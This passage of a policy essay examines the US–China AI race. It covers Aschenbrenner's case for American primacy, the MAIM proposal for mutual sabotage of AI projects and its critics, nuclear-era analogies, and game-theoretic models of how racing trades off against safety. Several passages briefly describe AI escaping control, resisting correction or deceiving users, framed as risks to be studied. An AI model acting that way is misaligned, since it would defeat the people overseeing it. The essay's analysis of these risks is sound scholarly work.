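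The commissioners' main premises were that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and collect the economic benefits for decades, especially where the first mover has an advantage, and that China is spending heavily to dominate those technologies and catching up fast. But they also found that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". They wrote that China was developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as drones and data processing. In their key findings on AI, they did not mention a Chinese project to build AGI, which the United States would have been racing against.

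All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, which also covers batteries, Taiwan and unsafe consumer goods. One of them, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Two other commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) a week after the DeepSeek sell-off. At the time, neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate AI much.

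Money is probably the least useful thing such a programme could offer. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $33 billion at today's prices, and the four largest American technology companies now spend that much in about two weeks. The government could help more by giving AI companies priority for chips and electricity, or by protecting their secrets. In November 2025 Trump started the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

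### The case for American primacy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects progress to speed up suddenly when AI takes over AI research. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because in that time AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it. He argues that within a few years armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed, and he fears that a dictatorship that had it could rule forever.

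Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would help with safety, because a country far ahead of its rival can pause for a few months to work on controlling its models, which a country level with its rival cannot risk. He wants the United States to "cash in" part of its lead in this way and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei wants a large American lead for a similar reason. The political scientist Graham Allison also thinks the United States can compete and win, although he expects the rivalry to be exceptionally fierce.

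In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues answered both men by setting out three risks of a race to superintelligence:

- **Losing:** at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.
- **War:** a race would encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions and make each side less sure of the balance of power. A state that expects to fall permanently behind may attack while it still can.
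- **Loss of control:** the winner's own AI might pursue goals that nobody intended and resist correction.

They support the third risk partly with a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50% or more. They argue that a race would make this risk worse because it takes time and money away from safety research and makes cooperation harder.

Rendall and colleagues raise two objections to Aschenbrenner in particular. He assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and it would then have to intimidate China's government or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes Washington would use its lead to work on safety, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A change of president could remove the second objection but not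 the first.

The United States has already tried to negotiate arms control while it had a monopoly on atomic bombs. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, built its own bomb with help from spies who had worked on the Manhattan Project, and tested it in August 1949. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would be a much greater advantage than the few bombs the United States had in 1946. If so, China would also have much more reason to attack before the United States got it.

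LawAI, a legal research institute, finds a similar problem in the idea that the winner would rule the world. If a country with AGI still could not stop its enemies' nuclear missiles, winning the race would not let it rule them. If it could stop the missiles, nuclear-armed states would take great risks to keep their deterrent, and the world would be in danger whoever won. A winner might still gain great wealth, but that is a weaker reason to accept the risk of war.

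### How mutual sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one country overwhelming power, but conclude that this is why nobody should try to get it alone. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, who chaired the American AI commission of 2021, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. In their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They reason as follows:

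1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons that defeat any rival, perhaps including a shield against nuclear missiles.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully, and would also suffer if it lost control of its AI.
3. They would therefore rather sabotage its project than let it finish.
4. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage.
5. A state that knows all this will not bid for dominance in the first place.

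The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers each refrain from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while a state would sabotage an AI project before it succeeded. The paper compares such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

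A state would begin with mild measures and go further only if its rival carried on. This sequence is called an escalation ladder:

- spying on the rival's project;
- covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
- missile or other physical attacks on data centres;
- attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Ordinary AI development should not trigger any of the attacks. Hendrycks's example of something that should is "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people.

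This would work only if both countries' AI projects remained vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences. Each was safer if the other could still retaliate, because neither would then be tempted to strike first. They likewise want states to avoid hardening their AI projects and to let rivals inspect data centres.

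*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against a secret American project to get superintelligence first, because the project could succeed only if rivals accepted permanent weakness, or the risk of human extinction, without trying to prevent it. The paper does not call for an end to competition. The rest of its strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen the American economy and armed forces.

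Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that it is unclear whether mutual sabotage is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later treated it as a forecast of what great powers will do. It has to be at least partly a forecast, because a threat of sabotage deters a state only if that state expects its rival to carry it out.

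### Whether a rival could see the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney argue that no single event in AI development is as clear as a nuclear attack, so a state could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack in response. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. A laboratory may look the same from outside when it moves from mostly automated to fully automated research.

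David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that the red line comes too late. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that wants to halt frontier AI development. If automated research quickly produces a decisive weapon, a rival that notices has very little time to act before it loses. Moving the red line earlier creates another difficulty, because developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies are unlikely to do better.

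AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for automated research could work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A government could, for instance, count chips without learning whether AI systems were improving one another. A former researcher at a frontier laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

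Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. But vague limits work better when everyone can see a violation, as they could with a blackout. A rival might never learn that a laboratory had automated its research.

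Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect it. Spying partly solves this problem, since intelligence agencies already watch foreign laboratories, most of which have poor security. It might reveal enough to justify demanding inspections, but probably not enough to justify a missile strike.

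### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers watch training runs closely and save copies of the model, so they can return to the last good one. The best-known cyberattack on physical equipment, the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In two kinds of war game Abecassis has joined, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. The games are a small sample and depend on the players' assumptions, but their results fit what happened in Iran, where Stuxnet delayed uranium enrichment without ending it.

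A calculation with invented numbers shows why delay may not be enough. Suppose a project costs *C* and is worth *G* if it succeeds, sabotage stops it with probability *s*, and the rival adds further punishment worth *H* whenever it stops the project. Giving up is worth nothing, and going ahead is worth

(1 − *s*)*G* − *C* − *sH*

Let *G* be 1,000, since the prize is supposed to be dominance over the world, and let *C* be 10. With no further punishment, a 90% chance of failure still leaves an expected gain of 90. Sabotage would have to work at least 99% of the time to make the gamble unattractive. If it works only 90% of the time, the further punishment must exceed 100, ten times the cost of the project, and the rival would be threatening something much closer to war. Governments often avoid gambles that will probably fail, even when the average result is good, which helps deterrence. But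 a government that expects to be conquered may take the gamble anyway.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and one that ignores it can lose no more than that unless the attacks spread to other targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival has to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and it may choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. If it protects its project against attack and refuses to talk, others at least learn what it intends. They also argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford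 and Delaney think developers may learn to spread training over many smaller sites, which would remove much of this vulnerability.

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so China would have more targets. But neither government could easily confine the damage to its rival. Many Chinese companies, for example, rent chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, so an American attack on those chips would also hit a friendly country and the data centres' other customers.

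A state could also steal a model instead of destroying it. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who apparently helped write the strategy counts theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft may be the most realistic kind. A thief doesn't have to damage anything, but the theft gives a second country a dangerous model.

### Whether it would lead to war

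China would have to decide whether sabotaging an American project was worth the danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If American officials expected that, they would not take the threat of sabotage seriously. Wildeford and Delaney therefore say the United States could instead harden its data centres and promise massive retaliation. They call this risky, but it would keep open the chance of an American victory.

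Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better computer security would make matters worse. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, and a state would have to choose between doing almost nothing and committing an act of war. But a laboratory left open to sabotage would also be open to theft.

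Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy, misjudge each other and perhaps attack even if no one had proposed deterrence, and that an agreed escalation ladder with regular talks would make that less likely. They also expect opinions about what counts as aggression to change, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

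This answer works well against critics who compare deterrence with a peaceful world, but less well against the alternative of agreeing on limits without first threatening to bomb data centres. The threat could also be premature. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, so Beijing may see no reason to threaten an American project, while an American threat against Chinese data centres would look like an attempt to keep China poor. The arrangement works only if both governments believe that superintelligence is near and decisive, but that belief would also make both more tempted to race. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research, though they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

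### How far the comparison with the bomb holds

AI is much harder to limit than nuclear warheads because the same model can do many kinds of work. A government can give up a warhead without harming its hospitals or factories, since the weapon has no other use. But a model that finds flaws in an enemy's network can also repair software, and a laboratory that makes it better at programming probably makes it better at AI research too. Much of the benefit of AI comes from ordinary use across the economy, so one crash programme is also less likely to decide the contest.

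Nuclear technology and AI also differ in ownership. American law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials in 1946, and Soviet law allowed no private industry. Private companies own nearly all frontier AI, and they have shareholders who want growth and customers in countries outside any deal between the United States and China. Governments can still control those companies, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. It is less clear that a government would stop its own companies while it feared falling behind.

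The comparison works best for materials. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, which only an enormous factory could produce, and advanced chips likewise come from a few extremely complex factories. Abecassis therefore proposes moving the red line back to chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see. However, companies sell millions of AI chips for everyday business, and the number a developer needs for a given ability keeps falling, as Kimi K2 Thinking showed. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a given bomb design, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI, so a limit on chips would have to become stricter over time.

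The difference from nuclear weapons that most weakens deterrence by sabotage is that AI progress is harder to detect. An American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test within five days, from radioactive dust over the Pacific. Training a model leaves no such trace. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is running a shopping website or automated researchers. Analysts disagree by several months about how far China is behind, even with released models that anyone can test. A laboratory could use its best model internally for a long time before announcing it.

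Unlike a nuclear bomb, a superintelligent AI could escape control and harm the country that built it without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. This should make both governments more careful than they were with nuclear weapons, since each has a reason to hold back even if it doesn't trust the other. But leaders will hold back for this reason only if they take the danger seriously and don't fear their rival more. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control", just as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communist rule.

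A state also could not deter such an AI once it had escaped. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence needs an opponent who weighs costs and changes course to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI might do neither. Threats can therefore influence only the people who build it, before it escapes.

### What the race for the bomb did to safety

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, the year the American project began in earnest. In November 1944 American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the following month because its original purpose had gone, but almost none of his colleagues did. The project had employed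 about 130,000 people at its peak. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists tested their first bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

The programme began as insurance against a German bomb and continued after captured papers showed that Germany did not have one. Momentum was not the only reason, since the war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue. An AI project on the same model would probably also continue despite evidence that China was not racing, especially since that evidence would be less clear than the captured papers.

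In 1942 some of the scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated that it almost certainly would not. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, put the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The figure comes from an interview he gave in 1959, so it may be more precise than the discussion was at the time. A risk of 10% or more would be at least 30,000 times as large. The physicists could also calculate the risk from known reactions, whereas there is no accepted way to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI.

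Haste does not explain every accident. Two Los Alamos scientists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after experiments with the same plutonium core in August 1945 and May 1946. Both accidents happened after Japan announced its surrender, when the wartime pressure to hurry was gone.

The missile gap of about 1960 was another false alarm. In August 1958, ten months after Sputnik, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed Soviet lead. In September 1961, after the first spy satellite photographs, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, partly in response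 to the American build-up.

Satellites corrected the missile estimate because launchers are large and stay in one place. Nobody has a comparable way to check what a rival laboratory can do in secret. If American officials overestimate a hidden Chinese project, or Chinese officials overestimate an American one, they may not discover the mistake for years.

Fear of a surprise attack also led the United States to keep armed bombers in the air. On 24 January 1961 one of them broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. Two more bombers on similar flights crashed in 1966 and 1968, scattering plutonium in Spain and Greenland, and the flights then ended. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, none of which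 caused a nuclear explosion.

The same competition produced better safeguards. The United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons with its European allies, where visiting members of Congress found them poorly guarded. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks, known as permissive action links, for these weapons so that nobody could use one without a code. As Rendall and colleagues note, the United States later shared information about the locks with the Soviet Union. It had good reason to, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could have started a war neither government wanted.

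Treaties took longer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper, offers nuclear policy as a template for AI because unstable deterrence led to the era of arms control. The order of events is right, but 18 years passed between Hiroshima and the first important agreements, with the Cuban crisis in between:

- **June 1963:** a direct communications link, the "hotline".
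- **August 1963:** a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.
- **September 1971:** an agreement to notify each other of accidents that could be mistaken for an attack, the closest precedent for a channel on AI incidents.
- **May 1972:** the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

These agreements made the competition less dangerous long before anyone scaled it back. The two countries kept building nuclear weapons, and the world total passed 60,000 in the 1980s.

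Rendall and colleagues draw on the locks to argue that a country should give away methods for keeping AI under human control, even to a rival, since nobody gains if the rival loses control of its AI. The argument is strong for some safety work, such as tests that reveal whether a model deceives its users. It is weaker for training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. A lock makes a warhead safer without making the explosion bigger, but this training also makes the model a better product and a better weapon, so American and Chinese laboratories would have more reason to keep the research to themselves.

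## Mathematical models of a race in which safety costs time

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to have a large lead partly because it would leave time for caution, while Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time away from safety work. Economists and other researchers have turned arguments like these into mathematical models. The models contain few facts about AI, so they can't predict how a race will end, but they show which assumptions each argument depends on. In the best-known model, the same formula supports both the case for a lead and the case for less hostility.

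### The basic model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. A journal published their paper in 2016. The rules are short:

- Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
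- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*.

Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. Enmity need not mean hatred, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster simply because coming first brings little advantage.

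Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can stay behind, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. To overtake, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d*. It stays behind if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

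*s* = min(1, *d*/*e*)

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.3 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the follower would cut its precautions and win.

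### A longer lead or less hostility

Doubling the lead in the middle row to 0.4 raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Halving enmity to 0.25 instead has the same effect. In this model, a larger lead and better relations with the rival both increase safety.

Chip controls could increase a country's lead but also raise enmity through the resentment they cause. If the lead rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. Anyone who uses the formula to defend the controls has to show that they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

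In the formula, a Chinese lead would also allow as much safety as an American lead of the same size, because all teams in the model care equally about disaster. Anyone who prefers an American lead on safety grounds must also assume that American developers would use it more carefully.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would get by dropping every precaution. Converting a real lead into these units requires knowing how much time full safety takes, which nobody knows. A seven-month lead would be about 0.58 if full safety took a year, and about 0.12 if it took five years.

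Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. By the same reasoning, a follower with such enmity would overtake whenever it could. The leader would have to limit its safety to *d*, as at *e* = 1, because a follower that has dropped every precaution can't go any faster.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states. In this model, a moderately hostile or much weaker follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is close behind cuts corners on safety in a gamble for an advantage, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. A short lead over a very hostile rival can therefore be more dangerous than a tie, whereas in the basic model a tie is always the most dangerous position.

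*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side does better by keeping to the bargain, so no outside authority has to enforce it. But when being first is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate, so the largest possible lead may not always be the safest.

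### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. They compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

The case with no information is the easiest to solve. Each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/µ. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because the team adds *ε* to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

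Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column, mainly because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. But it can lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

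Information also tends to raise the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while one that can't see the gap gains little from cutting them. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when enmity and µ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information.

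This result is not a case for secrecy in 2026, because laboratories now test their own models constantly and can't be totally ignorant of their capabilities. The remaining comparison is between teams knowing only their own capabilities and teams knowing everyone's, and either could be safer. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder trust. In their model, teams choose once and never see what the others did, so information can't help anyone keep an agreement.

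### Pacing and hidden capability

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that observe and respond to each other over time. They wrote the paper within two weeks of Amodei's call for slower progress. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

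A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by β for each unit of its rival's. Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and suppose that disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at half that rate and the risk is zero. Both firms are better off pacing if λ is above the growth they give up:

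(1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5

A firm whose rival will race regardless has a harder choice. By slowing down it loses the growth from its own progress and gets no slowdown from its rival in return, so caution pays only if λ is above

(1 − *g*)α = 1

Below a disaster rate of 0.5, firms that start level with safety will not keep pacing, and above 1, permanent racing is unstable. Between these limits, either pacing or racing can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other. As in the security dilemma, reliable talks could determine which one occurs. Faster safety research also helps. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms will pace even when the danger is much smaller.

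A lead has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in the older one. If the leader is not too far ahead of safety, it can stop and let the follower catch up, giving up its lead for a stable arrangement in which both pace. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide a new model for a time *L* before releasing it. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. With the numbers above, a disaster rate of 0.9 and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, pacing survives only if *L* is below about 0.6 periods, because a longer delay makes cheating worthwhile. Pacing can survive a delay of any length if the disaster rate is above 1, but no delay at all if it is below 0.5.

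More information therefore makes this race safer, because each firm can respond to what it learns. The United States and China will compete for years, so this model is the better guide to whether they should reveal their progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside laboratories and report on unreleased models. They think their results might also apply to the two countries, but it is harder to find an evaluator that both governments would let in than one that two American companies would accept.

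### Impatience, shared danger and the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how much of the hurry comes from each motive. Gan models three laboratories that each decide what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

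A laboratory that finishes a month sooner gains in two ways. Its reward comes earlier, which is worth 0.25%, and it has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, which is worth 2.5%. But each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two would bear the rest. To accept a month's delay, it therefore needs the total hazard to fall by three times its own gain of 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Gan's formula splits this hurdle into three parts:

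*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

*N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or impatience. The middle term arises because each laboratory ignores the danger to others. In the last term, π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, set at one half, and κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds. At Gan's κ of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A common rule for all three would account for the danger to everyone and prevent any of them from winning the prize by hurrying, so only the 0.25% would remain.

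| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The contest for the prize and each laboratory's failure to count all the danger from its own research multiply each other's effect on risk, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger from its own research, risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

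Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of real laboratories. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, and set κ to match. A large contest term follows almost directly from that choice, since impatience and shared danger are too weak to explain such a fast race. If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ fits. In surveys cited by Gan, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of such a catastrophe were 5 to 10%, but those estimates were not for a full-speed race.

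The comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Making all three spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk only to about 54%, because they also raise their research share to 75%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a similar effect among states, where making a technology safer can encourage riskier use of it. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for audits but doesn't limit their speed, would not slow the race.

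In Gan's model, complete openness would slow laboratories as much as a common rule would. If each laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real open-weight releases are delayed and omit much of the research, so some competition remains. Gan also warns that published findings reach foreign rivals. The same reasoning might apply between the two countries if laboratories in both published everything, but Gan models only one country.

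### Fragmented industries and scarce resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for common rules while still investing billions in it.

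Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources can allow for more safety as well as more speed when there are few firms, but they add to the danger when there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from a believable promise to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond much more weakly, and near the starting point they do not respond to a small slowdown at all. It is therefore still uncertain, even in theory, how much one country would achieve by slowing down first.

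Chip controls raise the price of compute for Chinese developers, but their effect on safety is uncertain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), show that the effect of cheaper compute depends on whether extra compute improves safety or performance faster. If it improves safety faster, a chip shortage could make a laboratory's model less safe. They also find that subsidising a much more careful developer often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm, since its rivals may respond by taking more risks. A government that favours its own companies because they are slightly safer could therefore make the race more dangerous.

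### When safety wins customers

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down or takes resources from speed, but much ordinary safety work also makes a product better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency that runs it pays for the mistake.

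Each business weighs the cost of accidents against the cost of collecting more safety data. In a simple version, its total cost is *K*/*k* + *qk*, where *k* is the amount of data, *q* is the price of each example and *K* is how much accidents hurt its profits. The cheapest choice is

*k* = √(*K*/*q*)

If accidents become four times as costly, the business buys twice as much safety. Competition generally makes these businesses spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others.

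The supplier's safety work benefits all the businesses, including those that compete with one another. The supplier can recover some of that benefit through higher fees, but not all, so it may do too little of this work. By the same logic, a developer that gives its weights away has even less reason to pay for safety training, because it collects no fee from people who run the model themselves. A good reputation could partly make up for the missing fees.

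Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, which changes the result because the company at fault does not bear the losses alone. Customers can leave a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, so the company has a reason to prevent it. They cannot punish the company this way after a disaster that also ruins its rivals. Competition may therefore improve reliability while reducing companies' efforts to prevent rare, very large disasters.

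### Which assumptions rest on evidence

China's lag in released models, roughly six to eight months, is one of the few quantities anyone has measured. Its value in the formula for *s* is unknown because nobody has established how long adequate precautions would take.

Revenue is a rough measure of the commercial prize, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, so coming second has been far from worthless. This suggests that enmity between companies selling today's models is well below 1. It is weaker evidence about later models if one of them could give its owner lasting dominance, and it does not show how much the two governments would mind losing.

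*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and choices depended on what the opponent had done before. Both findings fit the models, in which a follower is tempted to cut corners on safety and restraint depends on the rival's conduct. But the participants didn't answer to shareholders or voters, and their unsafe choices harmed nobody.

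The probability of disaster is based only on judgement. Most of the models also assume that a disaster would harm everyone equally. If a government thought an AI accident would mainly hurt the country where it happened, it would worry less about its rival's haste and more about its own.

### Two states with several companies each

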